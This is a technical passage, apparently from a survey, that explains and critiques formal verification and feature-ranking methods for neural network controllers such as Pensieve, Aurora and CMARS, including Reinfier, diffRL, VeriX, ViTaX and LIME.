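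Bound calculation without splitting is fast but often inconclusive. Its proofs are still valid, so an analyst who treats every inconclusive result as a possible change in the policy's output gets a lower limit on the required perturbation. That limit can serve as a conservative safety margin.

### Pensieve at two base inputs

Dethise and colleagues applied the mixed-integer method to Pensieve's network, which has about 110,000 weights. They scaled each shift by the feature's range and searched, to a precision of 0.001, for the smallest scaled shift that changes the most probable bit rate. The first base input is an invented case with constant throughput and an average buffer level. The second, from the test data, is a close decision in which several bit rates have a high probability.

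| Features that can shift | Required size, case 1 | Required size, case 2 | Run time, case 1 (s) | Run time, case 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.081 | 0.042 | 21 | 16 |
| Previous bit rate | 0.331 | 0.056 | 47 | 22 |
| All throughput | 0.288 | 0.085 | 135 | 73 |
| All throughput and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 | 551 | 32 |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 0.104 | 163 | 85 |
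| Buffer | 0.335 | 0.140 | 114 | 73 |
| Buffer, next chunk sizes and chunks remaining | 0.329 | 0.135 | 93 | 52 |

The close decision needs smaller shifts in every row. If the buffer's range is 0 to 60 seconds, the buffer must shift by about 20 seconds of video in the first case and 8 in the second. Of the three single measurements, throughput is the most important in the first case, followed by the previous bit rate and then the buffer, but the previous bit rate is the most important in the second.

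However, the reported bit-rate perturbations don't match the discrete values that this feature can take. Dethise and colleagues describe the changes as 1,850 to 300 kbps in the first case and 1,850 to 1,200 kbps in the second. On a range of 4,000 kbps, those are shifts of 0.388 and 0.163, but the reported sizes are 0.331 and 0.056. The reported sizes would make sense if the search let the bit rate vary continuously, because they lower it to 526 and 1,626 kbps, and the next permitted values below these are 300 and 1,200. With the larger sizes, the order is throughput, buffer, previous bit rate in both cases, so the most striking change in the ranking disappears.

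A smaller change between the two cases remains. The required shift in the buffer is slightly smaller than that in the latest throughput and download time together in the first case (0.335 against 0.342), but larger in the second (0.140 against 0.104). Importance depends on the state, but these two cases are weaker evidence for this than the table suggests.

The row for all inputs gives some idea of how the groups combine. If the scores changed linearly with the inputs, the reciprocals of the required sizes for the separate groups would add up to the reciprocal of the size for all inputs. In the second case, the throughput and download times give 1/0.062, and the buffer, chunk sizes and chunks remaining give 1/0.135. Inverting their sum gives 0.042, which matches the reported size for all inputs without any contribution from the previous bit rate. This is expected if the bit rate cannot change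 until the box is large enough for a full step. In the first case, the same calculation gives 0.124, but the reported size is 0.081, so the response is far from linear.

Dethise and colleagues also tested what happens if a measurement is missing or completely wrong. They let the chosen features take any value in their valid ranges and checked whether the decision could change.

| Features that can take any value | Case 1 | Case 2 |
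|---|---|---|
| All throughput | Can change | Can change |
| Latest throughput | Cannot change | Can change |
| All download times | Undecided after an hour | Can change |
| Latest four download times | Cannot change | Can change |
| Next chunk sizes | Cannot change | Cannot change |
| Previous bit rate | Can change | Can change |

The chunk sizes have an infinite required perturbation at both base inputs. Pensieve would make the same choice even if the inputs listed the next chunk as equally large at 750 kbps and 4,300 kbps. At the first base input, no value of the latest throughput or the latest download time changes the decision on its own, but shifting both by 34.2 percent of their ranges does. Testing these two readings separately would have missed their influence, as it did with the pair of thermometers.

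All but one of these checks finished in 7 to 13 seconds. The test of all eight download times in the first case reached the one-hour time limit. The solver had found no counterexample by then, but it had not covered every possible input, so the required perturbation could be finite or infinite.

A proof can also check whether a pattern seen in testing holds under other conditions. Pensieve rarely selects 1,200 kbps on test traces, but it might do so under other network conditions. Dethise and colleagues proved that 1,200 kbps is never the most probable bit rate when the last four throughput readings are all 1,200 kbps, whatever the values of the other 21 features. A client that samples from the probabilities can still select it occasionally.

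They also drew exact maps of the decision as buffer and throughput vary, with the other features fixed. The distance from a point on such a map to a decision boundary is the required perturbation. With six seconds in the buffer and throughput below 1,250 kbps, the policy chooses 300 kbps whether the last chunk was at 300 or 750 kbps. In a band between the areas for the two bit rates, the policy keeps the previous bit rate, which prevents rapid switching.

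### From single inputs to whole regions

Results at two base inputs provide little information about the rest of the input space. Zangooei and colleagues say that UINT, a 2023 framework by Huang, Lin and colleagues, has the same limitation because it also checks robustness around individual inputs. They instead let the base input vary over a whole region.

A region of inputs needs a different criterion for what counts as a change in action. If the policy chooses more than one action within a connected region, some inputs lie at a boundary between actions, where an arbitrarily small shift changes the decision. The smallest required perturbation is then zero for any such policy, so it gives an engineer no useful information. A direct jump between two distant actions is more informative, so Zangooei and colleagues search for perturbations that change the action by several levels.

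The tool diffRL gives the verifier two copies of the same network. The first receives an input x from anywhere in the region, and the second receives x + s, where s is a permitted shift. For every pair of actions that are too far apart, diffRL creates a query that checks whether the first copy can choose one action while the second chooses the other. The property holds if the verifier proves that no query can be satisfied, and a single counterexample disproves it. Dividing the problem this way is exact, and it keeps each query simple because the winning action in each copy is known in advance. For continuous actions, one comparison of the two means is enough.

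Each query ends as safe (proven to have no counterexample), unsafe (a counterexample exists) or unknown (no result within ten minutes). All shifts were at most 0.01. Some of the properties let only one measurement vary, so they test the policy's sensitivity to that feature. One checks that higher throughput never makes Pensieve drop by several bit-rate levels. The robustness properties let every feature vary at once, so they can't show which feature caused a jump.

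#### Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues tested two sizes of Pensieve network, with 103,174 and 27,142 weights, at six stages of training. Marabou doesn't support the way Pensieve's network splits its inputs, so they used Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN.

For the larger network at the end of training, fewer robustness queries were proved safe as the region covered more of each feature's range. The solvers proved ten of the twelve queries safe when the region covered the middle 60 percent of each range, six at 80 percent, and four at full coverage. At full coverage, two of the remaining queries were unsafe and six were unknown.

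These percentages overstate how much of the input space the proofs cover. With 25 features, restricting every feature to the middle 60 percent of its range leaves about three millionths of that space by volume, and restricting each to the middle 80 percent leaves about 0.4 percent. Trimming both ends also removes important states. If the buffer ranges from 0 to 60 seconds, the middle 60 percent runs from 12 to 48 seconds and excludes every state in which playback is about to stall.

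The smaller network earned almost the same reward as the larger one, and the verifier returned about 45 percent fewer unknown results for it on the throughput property. Violations of this property became rarer as the larger network trained, but a few remained at the end. Some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training, so a proof applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked.

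#### CMARS

CMARS divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users with similar needs. It has 19 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and chooses one of 15 or 30 capacity levels. Zangooei and colleagues tested networks with two or three layers of 32 units over the full input range. They counted a jump of at least 8 levels out of 15, or 16 out of 30, as a violation. The table gives the numbers of safe, unsafe and unknown robustness queries, in that order.

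| CMARS network | Queries | Gurobi | Marabou | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 15 levels | 56 | 42, 14, 0 | 12, 13, 31 | 38, 10, 8 |
| Three layers, 15 levels | 56 | 0, 24, 32 | 0, 41, 15 | 0, 17, 39 |
| Three layers, 30 levels | 210 | 189, 4, 17 | 169, 4, 37 | 186, 2, 22 |

No solver was best throughout, so running several is worthwhile. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer network, but Marabou found many more violations in the three-layer network with 15 levels. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60 percent of the settled queries could be settled by only one of the two solvers.

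The extra layer made the 15-level policy harder to verify and less stable, and none of its robustness queries were proven safe. The 30-level policies did much better. For the two-layer version, Gurobi proved 208 of the 210 queries safe and found violations for the other two.

In one of those violations, shifting the inputs by at most 0.001 moves the choice from 3 units of capacity to 29 when the network is almost idle, with few active devices and little traffic. In another, from the two-layer policy with 15 levels, the choice falls from 9 units to 1 when the queues are about half full. The score for 9 units drops from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch reflects a large change in the score and not just a near-tie between options. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that such states were rare in training. An engineer who tested only typical states would probably miss them.

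#### Aurora

For Aurora, a violation is the reversal described earlier, from raising the sending rate to cutting it, with μ = 0.25. With the original scaling, the rise and the cut would each be at least about 0.6 percent. Zangooei and colleagues checked whether three kinds of shift could cause a violation: a rise in the acknowledgment ratios, a fall in the latency ratios, and any shift in all nine features.

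All three solvers proved all three properties over the middle 70 percent of each range. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a counterexample to each property, while Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN ran out of time. So Aurora slows down in some states when delivery gets slightly better, and in others when delay gets slightly lower.

The proofs over the middle 70 percent may not cover the states that matter most. If the acknowledgment ratio runs from 0 to 1, the region stops at 0.85 and leaves out every connection with less than 15 percent loss. The region also excludes latency ratios close to 1, the bottom of the range, where a healthy connection sits.

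These results don't rank Aurora's features, because the two single-measurement properties had the same result and Zangooei and colleagues didn't test the latency gradient separately. To rank the features, the analyst would need to use the bisection loop to search for the smallest shift in each feature that causes a reversal anywhere in the region, which takes about ten times as many queries.

### Proven sets of features

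The analyst chooses in advance which feature or group a required perturbation describes. Two methods for classifiers instead use a verifier to choose the group, starting from a rough ranking of the features.

VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues, looks for a small set of features, called the explanation, such that shifting all the other features by up to e cannot change the output as long as those in the set keep their values. It goes through the features from least to most sensitive. For each one, the verifier checks whether the output can change when that feature shifts together with all those already found irrelevant. If the output cannot change, VeriX marks the feature as irrelevant. Otherwise, it adds the feature to the explanation, and the counterexample shows how the feature can contribute to a change.

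The explanation always includes any feature whose required perturbation is e or less, because the combinations the verifier checks include shifting that feature alone. It can also include features that matter only in combination with others. A different order might give a smaller set, but removing any single feature from this one would break the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues measured each pixel's sensitivity by setting it to zero or reversing its brightness and recording the change in the classifier's score. This tests only one shift per pixel, so it can miss the worst one. Missing it affects the order of the pixels but not the proof. On handwritten digits, with shifts of up to 5 percent, the explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 when the order was random. On traffic signs, with shifts of up to 0.5 percent, they averaged 357 pixels, compared with 384. Each explanation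 took an average of about three minutes for a digit and 14 minutes for a sign.

They then replaced the complete verifier with one that only calculates bounds. The explanations for digits grew to 331 pixels on average because every inconclusive feature had to stay in the set, but the time fell by about 40 percent. For traffic signs, the change made little difference, probably because bounds are usually tight enough for such small shifts.

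The choice of the shift size e matters as much as the order. For one image of a zero, no combination of 1 percent shifts could change the class, so the explanation was empty, but larger shifts brought more pixels into it. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis at several sizes to map how much each part of the image can shift without changing the class. The result is close to a map of required perturbations for nested groups of pixels.

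ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, tests whether a classifier can move towards one particular wrong class. Confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign, even if no-passing is the closer class. The same idea would suit a controller for which one wrong action is much worse than the rest.

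ViTaX ranks the inputs by gradient for a chosen class, then uses binary search to find the longest run from the top of the ranking that can shift by e without that class overtaking the original one. Binary search works here, as it does for box size, because the sets are nested. For 784 pixels it takes about ten checks, while VeriX takes one per pixel. In the paper's comparison, ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit against 700 for VeriX, and 47 seconds per traffic sign against 1,536.

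The set sizes from VeriX and ViTaX are hard to compare because the two methods prove different things. VeriX returns features that, when held fixed, keep the decision the same when the others are perturbed. ViTaX returns sensitive features that can all be perturbed without causing the chosen error. The ViTaX paper treats its smaller sets (121 pixels against 472 for digits) as better explanations, but a small set can also mean that the classifier is fragile, because perturbing a few more pixels breaks the guarantee.

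### What a proof leaves open

The solver's answers are exact for the network it encodes, apart from the search precision and tiny rounding errors. However, that network sometimes only approximates the deployed one. For example, RL-Cache, a policy that decides which files a server should keep, uses a smooth activation function that a linear solver can't represent. Dethise and colleagues replaced this function with a shifted ReLU and found that the difference rarely affected the output, but their proofs apply only to the modified network.

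A verifier also does not measure how likely an input is. A box includes histories that no real connection would produce, so the required perturbation can come from an unrealistic input. It is then a lower bound on the perturbation needed among realistic inputs. Proofs remain valid because they cover every input in the box, including the realistic ones. An engineer can exclude an unrealistic counterexample with a domain constraint and run the check again. Estimating how often a realistic counterexample occurs requires data from the running system.

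Network size is a harder limit. The Aurora network has only nine inputs and about 34,000 weights, yet two of three leading solvers could not prove or disprove its properties over the full ranges in ten minutes. Zangooei and colleagues also found that the share of unknown results varied widely between training stages of the same network, so size isn't the only cause. They suggest that later stages can have more complicated boundaries between actions, even when the policy behaves more as engineers expect.

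Faster methods can handle larger networks but lose some precision or certainty. On a small digit classifier, ViTaX took 31 seconds with an exact solver and 2 seconds with one that overestimates the range of outputs. For networks of up to about 694,000 weights, it used another solver, CP-Star, and took about a minute per image. The paper contrasts CP-Star with deterministic solvers, so these results probably have a weaker guarantee than a proof.

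## Both measures applied to one controller: the Aurora study

Yang, Zheng and Chen used a verifier to measure both importance and sensitivity on the same Aurora network in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (October 2024, revised February 2025). The program Reinfier verifies policies and explains their decisions, and a second program, Reintrainer, uses Reinfier's results to train policies that satisfy safety rules.

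### Reinfier and its breakpoint search

Reinfier translates properties into queries for existing verifiers. An engineer writes each property in a small language called DRLP, with one block for the input conditions and another for the expected output. The *Reinfier* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and Planet as the verifiers the tool supports well for reinforcement-learned policies.

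A DRLP script with some numbers left open is a template. One of the paper's examples is a robustness template with two open numbers, x_eps and y_eps. The property is that if the features stay within x_eps of their base values, the output stays within y_eps of the base output. Reinfier finds the breakpoints by varying every open number except the last in equal steps and bisecting on the last.

If only one feature can vary, this template is enough for both measures. Fixing y_eps and searching over x_eps gives the required perturbation, while fixing x_eps and searching over y_eps gives the sensitivity.

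Bisection can miss breakpoints if the answer switches more than once, so Reinfier can also test values of the last number at equal intervals. This is necessary for questions such as whether heavier packet loss always makes Aurora more likely to slow down. Bisection is enough for importance and sensitivity, because their answers switch at most once.

### Correcting the formulas

The formulas printed in the paper don't match this template. The importance property, in the notation used here, is

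for every x in the box of size e, N(x) ≉ N(x₀)

where ≉ means that the outputs differ by enough to count. No box can satisfy this, because every box contains x₀ itself, so the search would never find a breakpoint. The form that works is

for every x in the box of size e, |N(x) − N(x₀)| < t

and the required perturbation is the smallest e at which this property fails. Yang and colleagues' results must come from a property like this one, since the printed one would give no results at all.

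The slip may come from how verifiers work. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) explains that a query usually contains the negation of the desired behaviour. For importance, the desired behaviour is that the output stays close to N(x₀), so the solver searches for some x where the output does not stay close. The printed formula keeps the solver's condition but puts "for every" in front of it.

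The paper's definition of a change has a similar problem. The output counts as changed if N(x) ≥ N(x₀) or N(x) ≤ N(x₀), which is true of any two numbers. Adding the threshold t fixes this, so that the condition becomes N(x) ≥ N(x₀) + t or N(x) ≤ N(x₀) − t.

The sensitivity property requires every output in the box to be approximately equal to some value y₀. If "approximately" means within 0.1 and the outputs in the box run from −1 to 2, no y₀ satisfies this. The version that works requires every output to be within t of N(x₀), where t is the smallest value for which the verifier can prove this.

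Mistakes in encoding a property can change a verification result. An earlier study with whiRL, the verification tool that Amir and colleagues extended, reported a proof that Aurora would eventually slow down under persistent heavy loss with little delay. Reinfier found a counterexample. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to an incorrect encoding and report that the whiRL researchers confirmed their result was a mistake.

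### Four base inputs

Yang and colleagues chose four base inputs and describe each by a single value per feature, although the network takes ten readings of each.

| Base input | Latency inflation | Latency ratio | Send ratio | Network conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Delay steady at its minimum, no loss |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Delay steady at its minimum, half the packets lost |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Delay steady at twice its minimum, no loss |
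| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Delay steady at twice its minimum, half the packets lost |

The second input can occur when a sender transmits at twice the capacity of a link whose queue holds only a few packets, although heavy loss usually comes with long queues. Jay and colleagues included queues as short as two packets in training.

To measure importance, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest shift in each feature that changes the output by 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. To measure sensitivity, they used the same four numbers as shift sizes and searched for the largest change in the output. Each analysis has 48 results, one for each combination of three features, four base inputs and four numbers.

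Latency inflation ranked first on both measures at all four base inputs. It needed a much smaller shift than the other two features to change the output, and shifting it caused the largest deviation. The order of the latency ratio and the send ratio varied between base inputs. Changing the threshold did not substantially affect the order of the three features.

The thresholds cover a thousandfold range, but most of them are too small to matter much in practice. With Aurora's original scaling, an output change of 0.001 changes the sending rate by only about 0.0025 percent. The smaller thresholds also add little independent evidence, because the ranking depends only on the slopes when the shifts are small enough, and lowering the threshold further doesn't change it. The threshold of 1 is the most informative of the four, and higher thresholds would test the ranking further.

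### Why the two analyses agree

Yang and colleagues consider the agreement between the measures reasonable, because important features tend to have a large influence on the output. Some of this agreement was certain in advance because of how the measures are related. If one feature needs a smaller shift than another, it is also the more sensitive of the two at every shift size between the two required shifts.

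If one feature's lead in the importance results is large enough, those results determine which feature comes first throughout the sensitivity analysis. For example, shifting latency inflation by 1 might change the output by 10, while shifting another feature by 1 changes it by only 1, with both responses being straight lines.

| Threshold | Shift needed in latency inflation | Shift needed in the other feature |
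|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Each row determines the sensitivity ranking for sizes between its two shifts. Together, the rows cover every size from 0.0001 to 1, including all four in the study. The sensitivity analysis would still show how far the output moves, but it couldn't rank the other feature higher. Its results are therefore a useful check on the computation but not independent evidence that latency inflation matters most. If latency inflation's lead were less than tenfold, there would be gaps between the rows, and the sensitivity ranking at sizes in those gaps would be new information.

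### Units and impossible inputs

Yang and colleagues shifted all three features by the same amounts, without scaling them. If a single sender transmits 1 percent faster than its link can carry, the delay grows by 0.01 seconds per second while the queue fills, so latency inflation is 0.01. Once the queue is full, the link drops the excess packets and the send ratio is 1.01. A shift of 0.01 therefore represents the same overload in both features.

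The latency ratio, by contrast, keeps rising because delay accumulates. If each interval lasts about as long as the minimum delay, the same overload raises the ratio by about 0.01 per interval, from 1 to about 1.1 after ten intervals. An engineer who scaled the features by the effect of this overload would compare a shift of 0.01 in latency inflation with a shift of up to 0.1 in the latency ratio. Latency inflation would then be certain to keep ranking above the latency ratio only if the policy were more than ten times as sensitive to it per unit.

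Some of the shifts also produce impossible inputs. Neither ratio can be below 1, but several base inputs set one or both ratios to exactly 1, and the formulas allow downward shifts from there. Excluding the impossible values could only lower the sensitivity of the two ratios, so latency inflation would still rank first, though the order of the ratios could change.

Large shifts in latency inflation are a more serious problem. A value of 1 means delay is growing by one second every second. If all ten readings were 1, delay would have risen above its minimum, but the first two base inputs keep the latency ratio at 1, which means delay is at its minimum. The network was never trained on this combination, so some of the deviation for shifts this large may come from extrapolation.

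The largest shift in the study was 1, which is small for the send ratio, and another result in the paper suggests that larger shifts can have a very large effect. Yang and colleagues kept latency inflation within 0.01 of zero and the latency ratio between 1 and 1.01, and let every send ratio vary from 2 to 100. The output could then be as high as about 86, enough to more than triple the sending rate under the original scaling. Nearly all of this range must come from the send ratio, because the other features could hardly vary.

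In the same conditions, every send ratio had to be above 50.11, a loss of about 98 percent of packets, before the verifier could prove that Aurora always slows down. Aurora had little or no training on such extreme inputs, but they show that a ranking based on shifts of up to 1 may not hold for a fault that makes the send ratio jump to 50.

### Which readings moved

Yang and colleagues report one result per feature for each base input and level, but they don't say whether they shifted all ten of a feature's readings or only the latest, and their definitions allow either. They probably shifted all ten, because several of their other Aurora properties give a feature's whole history the same interval.

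All three features have the same number of readings, so none has the advantage of a longer history. The choice of which readings to shift could still affect the ranking. Suppose the output is four times the latest send ratio, plus three times the difference between the latest and oldest latency ratios. Shifting only the latest readings by up to e changes the output by up to 4e for the send ratio and 3e for the latency ratio, so the send ratio ranks first. If every reading can shift separately, the latency ratio's effect rises to 6e while the send ratio's stays at 4e, so the latency ratio ranks first. An effect like this could change the order the study found for these two features.

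### Latency inflation away from zero

Yang and colleagues suggest that latency inflation ranked first because all four base inputs set it to zero. Zero indicates a stable network, so even a small shift may mean that the network is becoming unstable and prompt Aurora to change its rate sharply. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because no base input has a nonzero latency inflation. The same ranking would appear if Aurora responded strongly to latency inflation at every value.

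Two other results in the paper give some indication of what happens elsewhere. For each of two inputs with non-zero latency inflation, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest combined shift that reverses the direction of the rate change. They measured its size by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared individual shifts.

| Base input (latency inflation, latency ratio, send ratio) | Output at base | Target output | Shift in latency inflation | Shift in latency ratio | Shift in send ratio |
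|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 10) | −1.119 | Above 0 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| (−0.7, 0.5, 1) | 7.275 | Below 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The shortest combined shift moves the most influential features furthest. For example, if the output is 3a + b and must rise by 10, the shortest shift raises a by 3 and b by 1, in proportion to their slopes. By this reasoning, latency inflation had the most influence at the first input but the least at the second, where its average slope would be less than half that of either ratio.

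At the first input, latency inflation apparently ranks first even though its value is far from zero, so a stable network can't fully explain its rank. The result at the second input suggests that it doesn't rank first everywhere.

This evidence is rough, however, because the shifts are large and the slopes probably change over that range. The second input also has a latency ratio of 0.5, which is impossible. For the first input, the paper's table centres the search on (0, 1, 1) but lists the base input as (2, 2, 10). The centre is probably a misprint, because the output changes much faster near (0, 1, 1). In another test at (0, 1.05, 1), shifts of 0.005 in the two latency features and 0.05 in the send ratio were enough to change the output by more than 0.3.

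A direct test would repeat the importance analysis with latency inflation at values such as −0.1, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.1, and with matching latency ratios. It would also need more than one network, since two training runs can produce policies that earn similar rewards but respond differently to their inputs. Jay and colleagues trained three copies of each network design, and ranking the features in each copy would show whether latency inflation ranks first in Aurora generally or only with one set of weights. The region-wide proofs by Zangooei and colleagues can't show this, because none of them shifted latency inflation on its own.

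### Sensitivity as a weight in training

Yang and colleagues also use sensitivity to train policies. Their method, Reintrainer, repeatedly trains a policy, verifies its safety properties and measures its sensitivities until the verifier proves every property. When the policy breaks a property during training, Reintrainer subtracts a penalty from the reward.

The penalty depends on how far the state is from the edge of the region the property covers. One example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. One property is that the car must not accelerate left when its position is between −0.60 and −0.40 and it is moving right at high speed. The penalty for breaking this rule is larger at −0.50 than at −0.41, where a small change in position would take the car out of the region.

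Distance alone ignores that the policy may respond more strongly near one edge than the other. Reintrainer therefore calculates a density for each edge, which is a one-sided sensitivity: the largest change in the output when the feature moves from the edge into the region by up to a fixed amount. The penalty is greatest at a weighted midpoint

m = (ρ_L·L + ρ_U·U) / (ρ_L + ρ_U)

where L and U are the lower and upper edges and ρ_L and ρ_U are their densities. If the densities for the car's position are 3 at −0.60 and 1 at −0.40, the midpoint moves from −0.50 to −0.55. A violation at −0.58 is then 40 percent of the way from the edge to the midpoint, up from 20 percent.

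To combine several features, Reintrainer typically uses

D = √(Σⱼ ρⱼ·hⱼ²) / Σⱼ ρⱼ

where hⱼ is feature j's distance on a scale from 0 at the edge to 1 at the midpoint, and ρⱼ is the density of the nearer edge, as divided by the midpoint. Features with a higher density count for more. But the formula also changes the overall size of the penalty. If every density is 100 times larger, the numerator grows by a factor of 10 and the denominator by 100, so D falls to a tenth of its value. A policy that responds strongly to its inputs therefore gets smaller penalties unless the engineer adjusts a separate scaling factor.

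Yang and colleagues tested the parts of this method on Pendulum, a task in which the policy swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there. They trained each version 20 times and evaluated each trained policy over 100 episodes. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Version | How it sets the penalty | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No penalty | −146.53 | 7.36 |
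| Const | Fixed penalty | −153.65 | 6.93 |
| Raw Dist | Sum of distances to the nearest edges | −152.88 | 10.60 |
| Dist | Combined distance D with every density set to 1 | −148.61 | 10.43 |
| Density | D with measured densities | −151.94 | 9.71 |
| Gap | Density, with the penalty reduced as the policy gets closer to satisfying the property | −144.79 | 9.58 |

Adding the measured densities lowered the mean reward by 3.33. Yang and colleagues think the short training run caused the drop. Learning begins after 10,000 steps and can produce a good policy by step 17,000, so the early densities come from a network that has not yet learned anything. They suggest turning density off when training is this short.

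The drop may also be due to chance. With 20 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between Dist and Density is about 3.2, almost as large as the difference. The change in penalty size could also be the cause, since Density changes both the weighting and the scale.

The improvement in the last row doesn't show that density helps. Gap multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the distance between the required property and the nearest one the verifier can prove. The factor is close to 1 when the policy is far from satisfying the property and falls to 0.5 as g approaches zero. Gap's mean reward was 7.15 higher than Density's, or about 2.3 standard errors, but only 1.74 higher than ordinary training's, a difference well within chance. Yang and colleagues did not test Gap with every density set to 1, so the full method might have done as well or better without the sensitivity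 weights.

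## Rankings estimated by sampling and gradients

Most studies that rank a policy's input features evaluate the network or its gradients at a limited number of inputs and combine the results into one score per feature. This is usually much faster than running a verifier, and it works with large networks and smooth activation functions that many verifiers can't handle. But most of these scores are averages, whereas required perturbation and sensitivity both depend on the single most effective shift. A feature that matters a lot in only a few states can therefore get a low score.

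### What each method estimates

The simplest method is to try several shifts of one feature and record the largest change in the output. It works for both measures but can miss the most effective shift. If the output changes only within a narrow spike that fills 1 percent of the permitted range, 100 random shifts will all miss it 37 percent of the time. Evenly spaced shifts limit this error if the analyst knows a Lipschitz constant L for the feature. If the test points are h apart, the change in the output anywhere between two neighbouring points is at most Lh/2 greater than the larger of the changes at those points.

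Random shifts work poorly for feature groups. Suppose the output is the sum of ten readings, each of which can shift by up to e. The output changes most, by 10e, when all ten readings shift by e in the same direction, but the best of 1,000 random shifts typically changes it by only about 6e. A search that follows the gradient finds the full 10e immediately in this case, though with other functions it can miss a spike in the output.

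The other common methods use some kind of average:

- Averaged gradients take the absolute slope |∂N/∂xⱼ| at many states and average the results. This approximates sensitivity to very small shifts.
- LIME's linear coefficients are roughly average slopes over a wide region, so rises and falls in the output can cancel.
- Permutation, for a policy, averages the absolute change in the output after shuffling a feature's logged values. This gives a typical change where sensitivity gives the largest, and the log determines the size of the shifts.
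- Shapley estimates average the absolute value of each feature's Shapley value over many states. If the effects of the features simply add up, the result is how far the feature typically moves the output from its mean.
- Variance shares are the Sobol indices described earlier. If the features are independent, a feature's total index is half the mean squared change from shuffling it, divided by the variance of the output. It is therefore closely related to permutation.

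All five are closer to sensitivity than to importance, because none of them searches for the smallest shift that changes the output by a given amount.

An artificial policy with four features shows what these methods can miss. Each feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the base input is 0. The output is the sum of four responses, one for each feature, called the line, step, spike and ripple. The line is 0.5x. The step is 0 up to x = 0.2, rises to 0.4 at x = 0.3 and stays there. The spike is 0 except between 0.49 and 0.51, where it rises to 1 and falls back. The ripple zigzags between −0.005 and 0.005, always with a slope of 2 or −2.

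| Quantity | Line | Step | Spike | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to shifts of up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Required perturbation for a change of 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.493 | None |
| Largest change when testing only −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at the base input | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Averaged absolute gradient | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coefficient of a linear fit over the whole range | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
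| Mean change after shuffling | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Share of variance | 68% | 29% | 3% | 0% |

The spike has the highest sensitivity and the step has the smallest required perturbation, but none of the estimates ranks either first. The linear fit, shuffling, Shapley values and variance shares all rank the line first. They give the spike a low score because it affects only one input in 100.

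The averaged gradient registers the spike but ranks the ripple first. The average absolute slope over a range of values is the total up-and-down movement of the output divided by the width of the range. The ripple's many tiny movements add up to a large total, even though they never change the output noticeably.

Ripples are a concern because training controls a network's outputs much more directly than its slopes. Adding the ripple to an accurate network changes its output by at most 0.005 but its slope by up to 2. Accurate networks can therefore differ in their derivatives, although Pizarroso and colleagues, citing Beck (2018), write that the derivatives will be the same however the network was built and trained, as long as it predicts accurately enough.

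Pizarroso and colleagues also describe methods that use only the weights. Olden's method multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds the signed products. If a network builds the step from two ReLU units, as 4·max(0, x − 0.2) − 4·max(0, x − 0.3), Olden's method gives the feature a score of 4 − 4 = 0, although the feature can move the output by 0.4.

### LIME weights for Pensieve

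Dethise and colleagues applied LIME to the trained Pensieve policy on 142 network traces. Each trace covers one 48-chunk video, so there were 6,816 decisions. For each decision, LIME gives each feature one coefficient per bit rate. They added up the coefficients' absolute values over the six bit rates, scaled the totals so that the 25 features' weights sum to 1, and averaged the weights over all decisions.

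The previous bit rate had an average weight of 0.377, the buffer 0.184 and the latest throughput reading 0.154. Together these three features account for 71.5 percent of the weight. The next feature, the second-latest throughput reading, had only 0.028.

The order of the lower-ranked features is less reliable. Dethise and colleagues warn that LIME is a local approximation and can be noisy. Taking absolute values prevents random errors from cancelling, so even an irrelevant feature gets a positive weight. This could be why the oldest of the eight throughput readings ranked seventh overall, ahead of five more recent ones.

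Video quality stayed close to normal when the other 22 features were fixed at their averages, which supports the ranking for the conditions in the traces. This result doesn't rule out large effects under other conditions. Every session also streamed the same video, so chunk sizes could vary only as much as they do within that video.

LIME's settings also affect the weights. Dethise and colleagues used the software's defaults, which divide each continuous feature into quartiles and estimate the effect of being in the same quartile as the base input. Suppose the output rises steadily with a feature and averages −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the four quartiles. These averages differ from the average of the other three quartiles by −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4, respectively. The middle quartiles therefore get a third of the weight of the outer ones, even though the slope is the same everywhere.

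This may explain two patterns in the results. The buffer's weight changes abruptly at 12, 16 and 20 seconds, forming four ranges, and is low between 16 and 20 seconds. Throughput's weight has a similar dip between 1,000 and 1,600 kbps, which surprised Dethise and colleagues because they expected the policy to pay equal attention to every value. If the breaks are quartile boundaries, the low weights don't show that the policy responds less to the buffer or throughput in those ranges.

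### Comparison with the verified values

Dethise and colleagues interpret a large weight as a sign that small variations in the feature are likely to change the decision. This is a claim about how much the feature must be perturbed to change the decision, and their later verification study computed that amount for the same controller at two base inputs.

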